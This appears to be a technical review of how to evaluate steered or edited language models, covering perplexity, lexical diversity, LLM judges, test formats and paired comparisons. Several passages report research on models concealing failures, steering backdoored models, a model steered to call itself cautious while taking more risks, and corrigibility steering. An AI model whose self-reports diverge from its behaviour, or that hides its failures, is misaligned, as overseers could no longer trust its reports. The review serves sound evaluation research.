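Perplexity fell both in a model that wrote coherent text and in one that collapsed into repetition. Only the enormous rise is easy to interpret. Averaging can also hide failures, because loops lower the average and nonsense raises it, so a batch containing both can score close to normal. The small rise in perplexity for VISPA, the system that steers towards human values, is therefore weaker evidence of fluency than it seems. The separate counts of repetition and gibberish are more informative.

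### Rare errors and misplaced confidence

Human-text perplexity has a different weakness: an important mistake may barely affect it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the simple task of copying a string of zeros and ones.

Suppose the model can copy every opening stretch of some infinite string, and is confident about each digit. Then for any sufficiently long stretch, there is another string that the model copies wrongly, although that string's perplexity is almost as low. The proof constructs it by changing a single digit. In a Transformer, the standard design for language models, changing one token among very many hardly affects the output, provided that the model encodes positions in one of the usual ways. The model therefore writes out the original string and gets the changed digit wrong. Perplexity averages the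 penalty for that error over the whole string, so the error has less effect in a longer string.

For example, if a model assigns a probability of 0.999 to each correct digit in a string of 1,000, its perplexity is about 1.001. If it assigns 0.001 to just one of those digits instead, its perplexity is still only about 1.008.

In one test, Gemma 3 4B had to copy a string of zeros and the same string ending in a one. As the strings grew longer, their perplexities moved closer together while the probability of copying the final one collapsed. The results were noisier than in a small model trained only to copy, partly because Gemma sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early. The theorem guarantees that such failures exist but not that they are common. Perplexity is still a risky check on an edit because it averages over the whole text. An edit that makes a model get one dose wrong in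 a thousand-word medical text could leave its perplexity on that text almost unchanged.

Perplexity also mixes up whether a model is right with how sure it is. Suppose a model answers two-option questions, always gives its preferred option the probability q, and is right a fraction a of the time. Then

log perplexity = −a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q)

A model that is right 80% of the time and gives its choices a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of about 1.65. One that is right 90% of the time but gives its choices a probability of 0.999 has a perplexity of about 2.00. The second model is more accurate but scores worse because each confident error raises perplexity so much.

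To see how often this happens, Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to classify whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On strings of up to 16 digits, the lengths used in training, copies with lower perplexity were nearly always more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 digits, the correlation turned positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities. They didn't test edited models, but an edit can change a model's confidence as well as its answers, so a modest change in perplexity on human text doesn't by itself show that the model has become better or worse at anything.

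### Forty-eight averages and one correlation of zero

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of perplexity as a measure of fluency. It covers four models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, three from the Qwen3 family and SmolLM3-3B. Each was tested in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests.

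They compared five ways of controlling the text:

- a prompt, such as an instruction that the model is a chatbot specialising in carrots
- further training on example sentences with LoRA
- ITI
- Contrastive Activation Addition, which adds a difference of averages
- Linear-AcT, which rescales and shifts each number in an activation so that the activations for unwanted text become distributed like those for wanted text

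The main task was concept injection, getting a model to write about a given concept when the prompt doesn't mention it. The 60 concepts were ten categories, such as vegetables and sports, and five members of each. Another model wrote 400 training sentences for each concept. The test prompts were 100 short requests such as "Tell a story" and "Describe a place", and each combination of model, method and concept produced 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens. A second task, toxicity removal, used prompts designed to provoke toxic replies.

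An LLM judge, the instruction-tuned OLMo2-32B, scored the continuations 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the prompt, and for how well they expressed the concept or avoided toxicity. A separate model, OLMo2-13B, supplied the probabilities used to calculate output perplexity.

When steering successfully injected a concept into a base model, fluency and instruction following dropped sharply, partly because the text became repetitive. Contrastive Activation Addition had the best balance of the three steering methods. Prompting and further training injected concepts more successfully and with better fluency, but all three steering methods removed toxicity better.

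Steering largely failed to inject concepts into instruction-tuned models. Their text stayed fluent, with average scores close to 2, but it was mostly indistinguishable from their unsteered text. Steering did reduce their toxicity somewhat. A high fluency score may therefore mean only that an edit has done very little, so evaluators need to read it alongside the score for the target behaviour.

Macocco and colleagues then averaged each measure for every combination of model and method, which gave 48 averages, and calculated rank correlations between the measures. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put items in the same order and 0 when their orders have no overall tendency to agree or disagree. The correlation with judged fluency was 0 for output perplexity and 0.81 for type-token ratio.

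When Linear-AcT steered SmolLM3-3B towards carrots, the model kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Repetitive text like this has a low perplexity, while good writing can have a high one. For example, Qwen3-8B, trained on sentences about socks and asked to describe a sound, wrote "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". Training of this kind often raised perplexity because the writing was more original. Short texts also tend to have a high perplexity because the scoring model has little context.

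The table gives the reported perplexities of four short texts and their type-token ratios, calculated from word counts that ignore capitalization.

| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated six times | 4.29 | 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.58 |
| A fairy-tale sentence about a rabbit dreaming of the sun | 17.47 | 0.90 |
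| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.86 |

Perplexity puts the loop first and the well-formed question last.

Macocco and colleagues suggest that perplexity may still be suitable for comparing models, though not for judging individual texts. This defence suits human-text perplexity better than output perplexity, because the correlation of 0 they found came from averages over whole sets of texts rather than individual texts. They studied only a few fairly small models and mostly concrete concepts, and they recommend testing each combination of model and method before using it.

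### What the type-token ratio misses

The type-token ratio takes little compute, and the correlation of 0.81 shows that it can pick out the combinations of model and method that produce bad text. But the correlation is between averages, so it doesn't show that the ratio can tell good texts from bad ones within a single batch.

Another problem is that the type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, even when the writing stays just as good, because writers reuse common words. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) relates this to Heaps' law, under which the number of different words in a long text grows as its length L raised to a power β below 1. The ratio is then proportional to L^(β−1). With β = 0.7, doubling the length would multiply the ratio by about 0.81.

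Edits often change the length of the text. In VISPA, one steering method produced comments about three times as long as another's, so comparing their ratios directly would favour the shorter comments. The same effect may account for part of the 0.81, since Macocco and colleagues mention that instruction-tuned models, which were the most fluent, typically wrote shorter texts.

The simplest remedy is to cut all the texts to the same length before counting. Another is the Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity, which *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) defines as the average number of tokens before a text's type-token ratio drops below 0.72. Text stuck in a loop drops below 0.72 much sooner than varied text does.

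Neither remedy deals with word order. Shuffling the words of a good paragraph makes it unreadable but leaves its type-token ratio unchanged. Text can also be worthless and still pass both a perplexity check, meant to catch nonsense, and a word-variety check, meant to catch loops. Franca and Tong, for example, built a program that lists the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web pages, in order of frequency, and starts again when it reaches the end. Its output begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of". They measured variety by the entropy of the words within each text, which is higher when a text uses many words about equally often.

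| Source | Output perplexity | Word entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written web text | 17.1 | 5.48 |
| Best perplexity among the trained models | 19.3 | 5.39 |
| Repeating list of 400 common tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 |

The list came close to the best trained model on perplexity and beat human writing on variety. It was also identical every time, which no measure computed on one text at a time can detect. Edited models may realistically have a milder version of this problem. Macocco and colleagues found that the more successfully a method injected a concept, the more alike its continuations became. Some similarity is inevitable when every text is about the same concept, such as carrots, but they attribute part of it to broken outputs that just repeated the concept. An evaluator can check for this by measuring how similar the outputs are across different prompts.

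Macocco and colleagues doubt that the type-token ratio would still work for more refined methods, which may do subtler damage than making the model repeat the target. A steered answer can lose evidence or formality while still using varied words. Perplexity is also of little help here because it correlates only weakly with such changes in discourse.

### What an LLM judge can distinguish

An LLM judge may help with these problems because it can take account of word order and meaning, but some judges are less reliable than others. In Franca and Tong's experiment, three of four judges ranked the repeating list and three other programs that produced nonsense below every trained model. The fourth often called both texts in a pair poor and declared a tie. The best judge's rankings had a correlation of 0.67 with rankings based on 300 human choices between short extracts, while the fourth judge's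 had almost none.

A judge's fluency scores depend on its scale and instructions. The judge used by Macocco and colleagues gives 0 to text that is incomprehensible or repetitive, 1 to text with noticeable errors or awkward phrasing, and 2 to text that is almost perfect. This scale can't separate good text from excellent text, so if an edit turns a precise, well-argued answer into a vague but grammatical one, the score can stay at 2. Averaging loses more detail, since an average of 1.5 could mean that half of the texts are awkward or that a quarter are gibberish, with the rest scoring 2.

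To check the judge, Macocco and colleagues scored a random sample of texts themselves, without knowing which method had produced them. They report agreement as a weighted kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The weighting treats a two-point gap between scores as a worse disagreement than a one-point gap.

| Criterion | Kappa | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart |
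|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity removal | 0.856 | 172 | 28 | 0 |
| Concept injection | 0.779 | 992 | 141 | 55 |
| Fluency | 0.620 | 1,004 | 169 | 15 |
| Instruction following | 0.456 | 817 | 326 | 45 |

On 30 texts that all the human raters scored, the average agreement between raters was 0.82. The judge is therefore a fair substitute for a human rater when scoring concept injection, a somewhat worse one for fluency, and a much worse one for instruction following.

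The low agreement on instruction following came mostly from 176 texts that the judge scored 2 and the raters scored 1. Many of them restated the request. For example, a model asked to explain a belief would define the word "belief" instead. Without these texts, agreement would be close to that for the other criteria. But they matter when testing an edit, because an answer that stays on topic without doing what the user asked is a plausible side effect of steering.

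The judge also gave 72% of all the texts the top score for instruction following. When most texts get the top score, it is hard to tell whether one method is better than another. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) has a more extreme case, in which coherence scores for English dialogues averaged between 2.98 and 3.00, at the top of the scale. Results in English also may not carry over to other languages. For the same kind of dialogue in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, the judges' coherence rankings changed from one language to the next.

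Simple agreement is also misleading when most texts get the same score. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the median expert score for fluency was 5 out of 5 for 86% of 1,600 summaries. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would agree with the experts 86% of the time without distinguishing good summaries from bad ones. The two real judges matched the experts on only 13% and 25% of the summaries, mostly because they were harsher. Their unrounded scores still ranked the summaries somewhat as the experts did, with rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.30 on fluency, and 0.44 and 0.41 on relevance. Anyone relying on a judge should therefore check how well it ranks texts as well as how often it gives the same score as a person.

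People disagree about fluency too, which limits how well any judge can do. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), two human annotators rated the fluency of 100 texts from steered diffusion models. They gave the same score to 66% of the texts, with a kappa of only 0.24. After their disagreements were settled, the judge matched the final fluency score 73% of the time, compared with 97% for topic and 99% for sentiment. The judge was most reliable at the extremes of its five-point scale and matched people only 55% of the time on texts it scored 3. A judge can therefore identify very disfluent text fairly reliably, but small differences in the middle of the scale may be noise.

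Even a perfect fluency judge would miss fluent text that is out of place. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) describes steering a model to write fiction in the style of Joseph Conrad. Besides becoming incoherent, the steered text sometimes sounded like a chatbot, and one passage gave the number of a suicide and crisis helpline. That sentence is fluent, and the judge in the carrot experiments had instructions to ignore relevance and the wider context when scoring fluency. Only a separate criterion, or a reader who has the rest of the story, would catch it.

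Some damage builds up over several replies. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty while instructing it to conceal its own failures. In five-turn conversations, adding the same vector to every token kept judged coherence close to that of an unsteered model with honest instructions. Fewer than 5% of four-word sequences within any one reply were repeats, but the steered model reused its own sentences and phrases across replies more than the unsteered one did. Herbster and colleagues found this by counting the sentences in each reply that closely resembled one from an earlier turn and comparing that count with the unsteered model's, since any long conversation contains some repetition. The same kind of steering also lowered the model's MMLU score by about 13 percentage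 points.

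## Testing whether the edit worked: formats and averages that hide failures

Researchers test the target behaviour itself because even a perfect measure of fluency wouldn't show whether an edit had achieved its purpose. The result can depend on the form of the test as much as on the edit. A steering vector may work when the model picks from a list of options but fail when it writes its own answer. Averages can also hide failures, because an edit can improve an average score by changing something other than the target.

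### Multiple choice and free text

Multiple-choice tests are popular because they are fast and need no judge. Researchers give the model a question with two possible answers and compare the probability of each before and after the edit. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) points out that many tests of behaviour and personality reduce each response to a single token, such as "Yes" or "No". An edit can pass by changing that one token, even if the model would still write much the same answer in free text.

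Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta, towards corrigibility, a willingness to let its developers change it. They then asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. When the prompt listed the options "Yes" and "No", the model chose "Yes". When the prompt left them out, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. The steering worked only in the multiple-choice format because the vector came from multiple-choice answers.

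They propose four requirements for a test of steering:

1. The model should respond to open-ended prompts like those it will meet in use.
2. The test should take account of the probabilities behind the model's words as well as the words themselves.
3. Scores should be comparable across behaviours. Counting words such as "bride" and "honeymoon" works for a vector that makes a model write about weddings, but abstract behaviours have no such vocabulary.
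4. Researchers should compare the results with those of the unedited model, which may already show the behaviour.

Word probabilities can reveal an effect that a single answer doesn't show. Pres and colleagues steered a model towards short-sightedness and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. The model said it would wait, but at the word that settled the choice, steering had raised the probability of "immediate" to 0.39, equal to that of "latter". In the unedited model, "immediate" was not among the ten most likely words.

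The short-sighted words in the steered model's top ten have a combined probability of about 0.56. A researcher would therefore miss the change about 44% of the time with one sampled answer, but less than 2% of the time with five.

To meet their own requirements, Pres and colleagues used sets of 50 open-ended prompts. GPT-4 wrote two continuations for each prompt, one showing the target behaviour and one showing its opposite. The researchers measured how much steering changed the log-likelihood of each continuation, after rescaling. The table shows results for the hardest quarter of the continuations, where the unedited model favoured the target least.

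| Steering | Rise for the target continuation | Fall for the opposite continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention, towards truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition, away from made-up claims | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition, towards corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition, towards short-sightedness | −0.02 | 0.05 |

A test that recorded only the gap between the two continuations would count all four vectors as successes. But the short-sightedness vector made both continuations less likely, and it widened the gap by 0.03 only because the opposite continuation fell more than the target one.

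Reporting the two changes separately solves that problem, but the model in this test only assigns probabilities to text from GPT-4, so the test can't detect loops in the model's own output. Pres and colleagues also acknowledge that using GPT-4's continuations to test a Llama model may distort the results.

Multiple-choice tests of general ability have a similar weakness. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues steered 16 models that contained backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. They found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. This is unsurprising, since a model needs only one good token to choose the right letter but hundreds to write a good explanation.

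The reverse can also happen. The honesty steering by Herbster and colleagues lowered a model's MMLU score but barely affected the judged coherence of its written answers. An evaluator therefore needs to test both multiple-choice and written answers.

### Steered summaries

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) tested steering on summaries. Summaries are useful for finding side effects because a reader can check every claim against the original document.

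The researchers used thirteen models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion weights. The documents were chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers, usually 250 for each setting. The four targets were topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. For each, the researchers built a difference-of-averages vector from 100 contrasting pairs of texts and applied it at strengths from −5 to 5.

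They measured the quality of each summary on its own, using perplexity and the share of two-word sequences that were distinct. They also compared it with a human-written reference summary, using one measure that counts shared words and another that compares meaning.

In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, similarity to the reference summaries stayed stable at sentiment steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fell steadily outside that range. Toxicity steering substantially damaged the text at any strength above 1. Across all the models, strengths beyond 2 in either direction clearly harmed the text, though strong steering harmed larger models less.

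As steering strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the target, then repeated words associated with it. Steering towards positive sentiment sometimes added happy events that were not in the source, and steering towards negative sentiment added distinct unpleasant details. Invention was more common with sentiment than with readability, which is mostly a matter of style.

An invented happy event is easy to miss. It raises the sentiment score, so a test of the target behaviour counts it as a success. Fluency and word-overlap scores may barely change, because the sentence may be fluent and one false detail affects only a few of the words that a summary shares with its reference. Braun and colleagues accept that their automatic measures can't fully capture subtle inventions. A multiple-choice test could not reveal them at all, because the model only chooses among given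 answers.

A target score can also reward broken text, as it did for toxicity. The models had safety training and produced almost no toxic summaries until the strength reached about 2. By then, they often repeated toxic words in loops instead of writing summaries.

Braun and colleagues also compared steering with simply asking for the target in the prompt. These are average scores for news summaries by a Llama model with 1 billion weights:

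| Property | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for the target | Steering at α = 1 | Steering at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment, from −1 to 1 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading difficulty (target: lower) | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity, from 0 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Average reading-difficulty scores can mislead. When the steering strength rose from α = 1 to α = 2, the spread of the scores doubled, from 2.8 to 5.7, so the summaries had become much less consistent, and some had probably broken down. From the averages alone, steering at α = 2 seems only to have simplified the text a little less than steering at α = 1. In a slightly larger Llama model, the text degraded so much above a strength of 2 that different measures of readability stopped agreeing.

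Prompting had a negligible effect on quality, and in larger models it controlled the text about as well as steering did. Combining the two gave the strongest control. In a Gemma model with 12 billion weights, steering at a strength of 0.5 with a suitable prompt shifted sentiment about as much as steering alone at 1.5. But the combination increased the damage at high strengths, so a strength that is safe with a neutral prompt may not be safe with one written to produce the target.

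### Correct answers in the wrong format

Free text is difficult to mark because software must first find the answer. Vu and Nguyen (2025) ran into this problem in *Angular Steering*, where they tested a method that rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector to them. They built the plane around a direction for refusing requests and measured side effects on six benchmarks, each reduced to 100 questions. One of these, tinyGSM8K, consists of math word problems.

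They marked the answers in two ways. Strict matching accepts only an answer in the expected format, while flexible matching takes the last number in the text as the answer. Suppose the correct answer is 18 and the expected format is a final line reading "Answer: 18". A model that ends with "so she earns 18 dollars" is marked right only under flexible matching. Flexible matching can also produce errors. If the model ends with "she earns 18 dollars, which is 2 more than yesterday", it takes 2 as the answer.

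At rotation angles from 160° to 280°, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct often found the right answer but didn't put it in the expected format, so its strict score was much lower than its flexible score on the same outputs. Its scores on the other benchmarks also dropped over this range, so format wasn't the only problem. Vu and Nguyen suspect that another feature in the plane was interfering.

Reporting both scores helps to separate the two kinds of damage. Here is an invented example:

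| Model | Strict accuracy | Flexible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 70% | 72% |
| Edited | 40% | 69% |

Together, the two scores suggest that the model can still do the problems but has mostly stopped following the format. Someone who saw only the strict score would think the edit had ruined the model's mathematics, while someone who saw only the flexible score would think it had done almost nothing. The change in format matters a great deal if another program has to read the answers, but very little if a person does. Some tests of weight edits instead make the edit look more successful than it was, because they supply the model with part of the correct answer.

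### What a model reports and what it does

Some tests ask a model to describe itself. A team that wants a more cautious model might steer it and then give it a personality questionnaire, which is quicker than watching how it behaves. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether this shortcut works in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They steered four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, using the same vectors at the same strengths whether the models were filling in questionnaires or making choices involving risk.

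The choices came from two games that psychologists use to study people. In one, the player decides how many cards to turn over, winning more with each good card but risking a loss. In the other, the player earns more by pumping up a balloon but loses the reward if it bursts. One questionnaire covered general personality, and the other had direct questions about willingness to take risks.

Kocielnik and colleagues built the vectors from four kinds of material: instructions to take or avoid risks in a game, the model's own choices in a game, descriptions of people who like or dislike risk, and broad personality profiles that never mention risk. For comparison, they steered each model with eight random vectors. The table gives the median effects in standard deviations of the random vectors' effects. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random vectors'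 average, in the intended direction.

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of attitudes to risk | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors built from descriptions of people passed the threshold in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests but in none of the 40 choice tests. Vectors built from the model's own choices passed in all 16 choice tests but hardly affected questionnaire answers. The pattern held at strengths from half to eight times the standard. A team that relied on questionnaires would therefore have approved vectors with no reliable effect on risk-taking and rejected the ones that changed it most.

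The vectors built from the model's own choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect when Kocielnik and colleagues tested them on the other game. Replacing a questionnaire with a single behavioural task therefore doesn't solve the problem.

The vectors built from instructions seem to be an exception, because they affected both choices and questionnaires. But one of the instructions was "Flip as many cards as possible", so its vector may partly encode a preference for large numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions tied to such shortcuts, including quantities, task wording and response format. After that, the instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on choices, compared with 74% for the vectors built from the model's own choices.

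The vectors that changed choices were almost at right angles to those that changed questionnaire answers, so Kocielnik and colleagues could control the two separately. When they added one vector of each kind, choices and answers moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the questionnaire vector, choices and answers moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases. Someone could therefore steer a model to describe itself as cautious while it takes more risks.

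This is strong evidence against relying on questionnaires to test for risk-taking, but it covers only one trait and four fairly small models. The games are also far simpler than real work. Kocielnik and colleagues read each choice from the probabilities of the answer tokens, so even their behavioural tests resemble multiple-choice questions. A model carrying out a task with many steps might behave differently.

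### Combined scores

A test that measures several qualities produces several numbers, and researchers often merge them to rank methods. *AXBENCH* (2025) is a benchmark for comparing steering with prompting and further training, mainly on Gemma-2 models. An LLM judge gives each long-form output 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expresses the target concept (C), how relevant it is to the request (R) and how fluent it is (F). The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three:

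combined score = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

The harmonic mean of the three scores is zero if any one of them is zero, so a method can't make up for unreadable text by expressing the concept strongly. This makes it better than an ordinary average, which would give 1.33 to gibberish that earned full marks for concept and relevance.

But the combined score doesn't show what went wrong:

| Output | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Combined |
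|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses the concept but only partly answers the request | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Answers the request well but barely expresses the concept | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Shows no trace of the concept, otherwise perfect | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeats the concept in an endless loop | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first output, (2, 1, 2), scores 3 / (1/2 + 1 + 1/2) = 1.5, and the second, (1, 2, 2), scores 3 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. The first edit has a side effect and the second is too weak, so an engineer would want to reduce the strength of the first and increase the strength of the second. The two outputs that score zero differ even more, because one comes from an edit that did nothing and the other from an edit that broke the model.

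When researchers average over many outputs, the order of the calculation also matters. Suppose half of the outputs score (0, 2, 2) on three criteria and half score (2, 0, 0). The harmonic mean for every output is zero, so the average is zero. But averaging each criterion first gives (1, 1, 1), whose harmonic mean is 1. A method that never produced an acceptable text would then get a middling score.

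The combined score also gives all three criteria equal weight, even though judges are less reliable on some than on others.

### A better bias score with as much bias as before

A score for a single behaviour can hide the same kind of confusion if it depends on several types of output. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper by Raedler, Li and colleagues, compared the effects of steering against social bias in pretrained (base) and fine-tuned models.

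In pretrained models, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype, and aggregate scores hid the difference. One term for the degree to which an edit affects a model as intended is "intervention fidelity".

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model completes sentences about a group of people, and each completion is stereotyped, contrary to the stereotype or unrelated to it. The bias score is the percentage of completions that are stereotyped, excluding the unrelated ones. A score of 50% means the model produces stereotyped completions as often as contrary ones.

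| Model | Stereotyped | Contrary | Unrelated | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48% | 32% | 20% | 60% |
| First edit | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Second edit | 48% | 48% | 4% | 50% |

Both edits bring the bias score to an ideal 50%, so the score alone gives no reason to prefer the first edit, which makes stereotyped completions less common. The second leaves them as common as before and improves the score only by replacing unrelated completions with ones that contradict the stereotype.

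Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning makes a model's activations spread less evenly across directions, which makes unrelated behaviours harder to separate. Their study covers only social bias. Still, the difference between pretrained and fine-tuned models is a good reason to test an edit on the version people will use, since a vector that works on the pretrained version may do something else after fine-tuning.

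### Choosing a format and reporting the results

Multiple-choice tests are most useful early on, when an engineer has to compare dozens of layers and strengths and quickly discard the ones that have no effect. They are a risky basis for the final decision unless the finished product will also choose from fixed options. Anyone steering a model that writes summaries should judge it on several summaries of each document and check some of them against the source. If the goal is to change a model's behavior, the test should include at least two different tasks where the change could appear.

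An average is more informative with a count of how many inputs got better and how many got worse. An edit that fixes 10% of a model's answers and spoils none raises accuracy by 10 percentage points, but so does one that fixes 25% and spoils 15%. The second may be unacceptable if users rely on the answers it spoils. Tan and colleagues found that the same vector can have opposite effects on different questions, so mixed results like these are likely in practice.

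*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) gives a good example of fuller reporting. It covers training and steering that make models rely more on the text in their prompt. At a strength of 20, steering a small model helped on 10.2% of inputs and hurt on none. Results on other tests appear beside that gain:

- Accuracy on MMLU went from 42.3% to 40.0%, and on ARC, a set of science questions, from 75.4% to 75.2%. A random vector of matching size had comparable effects.
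- Accuracy on questions that the model had to answer from memory was 31.6% without steering and stayed between 31.2% and 32.4% at strengths up to 25. It fell to 29.8% at 30 and 28.2% at 40.
- The model's next-token probabilities changed more as the strength increased, and at each strength they changed 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as with a random vector.

The results at several strengths, not just the chosen one, show roughly where the damage begins. The random vector shows how much of the change adding any vector of that size would cause.

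With 1,000 questions, the drop of 2.3 percentage points on MMLU is only about one standard error. It could easily be chance, or it could be a real loss that the test was too small to confirm. A report that an edit caused "no significant change" should therefore include the number of questions and the smallest loss the test could have detected.

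## Comparing edited and unedited text side by side

Perplexity, fluency ratings and tests of the target behaviour all measure something an evaluator chose in advance. Comparing the edited and unedited models' answers to the same prompt side by side is the most direct way to find changes that nobody thought to measure.

### How a paired comparison works

Both models get the same prompt and use the same rule for picking each token, so that only the edit varies. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The unedited model then gives practically the same answer every time, so any difference within a pair comes from the edit. If tokens are picked at random according to their probabilities, two answers from the unedited model will differ as well. The evaluator also needs pairs of answers from the unedited model alone in that case, to measure how much they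 differ by chance.

Comparing the two models' outputs prompt by prompt makes small changes easier to detect, because scores can vary widely between prompts. Suppose a judge rates formality from 0 to 10. The unedited model scores 9 on a legal question, 5 on a recipe and 1 on a joke, and the edited model scores 8, 4 and 0. The averages, 5 and 4, are close together compared with the spread of each model's scores. But on each prompt, the edited model scores exactly 1 point lower.

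Before scoring anything, the evaluator shows some of the pairs to a reader or an LLM judge and asks an open question, "How do these two texts differ?" The common answers then become fixed criteria for scoring more pairs. The open question comes first because a fixed test can only detect what its designers built it to measure, as Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They used the open question to compare a Qwen model with a version trained further on risky financial advice. Besides the harmful advice, they found that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

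A judge that has to name a difference will usually name one, even if it isn't real. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, therefore test each reported difference on new text. One language model reads about 20 pairs of edited and unedited text and describes how they differ. Another reads that description and a single answer to a new prompt, without being told which model wrote the answer, and rates how well the answer fits the description of each side. The description is accepted only if these ratings distinguish the edited model from the unedited one better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

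They applied this to a Llama model after ten factual edits with ROME. On a standard set of 135 personality tests, the probability of answering "Yes" changed by only about 0.015 on average. But when the model answered the same material in free text, about 41 of 135 descriptions passed the blind test. The edited model described entertainers as political figures and kept bringing up Belarus, the Soviet Union and Albania, a topic nobody would have put on a checklist. One of the ten edits had inserted Tirana, Albania's capital, as the city where a man was living when he died.

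### From 1,028 differences to 15 dimensions

In October 2026, Adarsh and colleagues used a paired comparison to study activation steering. They steered three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, towards and away from eleven behaviours, such as seeking wealth or condoning physical force. Each behaviour had its own dataset of 300 to 1,000 two-option questions, 8,284 in all. Every model answered in free text, with greedy decoding, once without steering and once at each of eight strengths. The comparison then had four steps:

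1. **Open question.** An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read 288 pairs spread across behaviours and strengths and named the ways in which the texts differed. This produced 1,028 candidate differences, many of them duplicates or noise.
2. **Merging.** One person combined similar candidates and dropped rare ones, which left 26 dimensions of discourse.
3. **Scoring.** The judge scored both texts in each pair on every dimension, from 0 (absent) to 2 (strongly present), citing words from the text as evidence.
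4. **Human check.** A person scored 120 pairs in the same way. Adarsh and colleagues kept the 15 dimensions on which the person and the judge agreed well enough about which text had more of the quality.

The standard for agreement was not very demanding. Twelve of the dimensions had to reach a weighted kappa of at least 0.41, and their average was 0.48, lower than the 0.62 that Macocco and colleagues found for fluency. The other three (ambiguity, contradiction and metaphor) appeared in fewer than 15% of pairs, too few for kappa to be reliable. Agreement on these three was about 0.9 on measures designed for rare labels, but much of that is agreement that neither text had the quality.

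Agreement was often higher on which text had more of a trait than on the scores. For self-reference, meaning how much a text refers to its own author, kappa was 0.55 for which text had more but only 0.14 for the score. This is a good reason to have judges compare two texts instead of grading each one alone.

The 11 rejected dimensions include hedging, persuasion and use of examples. Steering may well change these too, but the judge's scores for them were too unreliable to tell.

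### What steering changed

Adarsh and colleagues tested every combination of three models, 11 behaviours and 15 dimensions, 495 in all. For each one, they ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs by size and checks whether increases or decreases dominate. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. 424 tests were significant, so at most about 21 of those should be false alarms.

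| Dimension | Effect of steering |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | More in 94% of tests |
| Contradiction | More in 91% |
| Metaphor | More in 76% |
| Repetition | More in 61%, mostly in Qwen and Gemma |
| Self-reference; openness to other viewpoints | Often more |
| Formality | Less in 46%, more in 30% |
| Claims supported by evidence | Less in 49%, more in 33% |
| Reasoning depth; contextualization (guidance on how to interpret the answer) | More in Qwen, less in Llama and Gemma |
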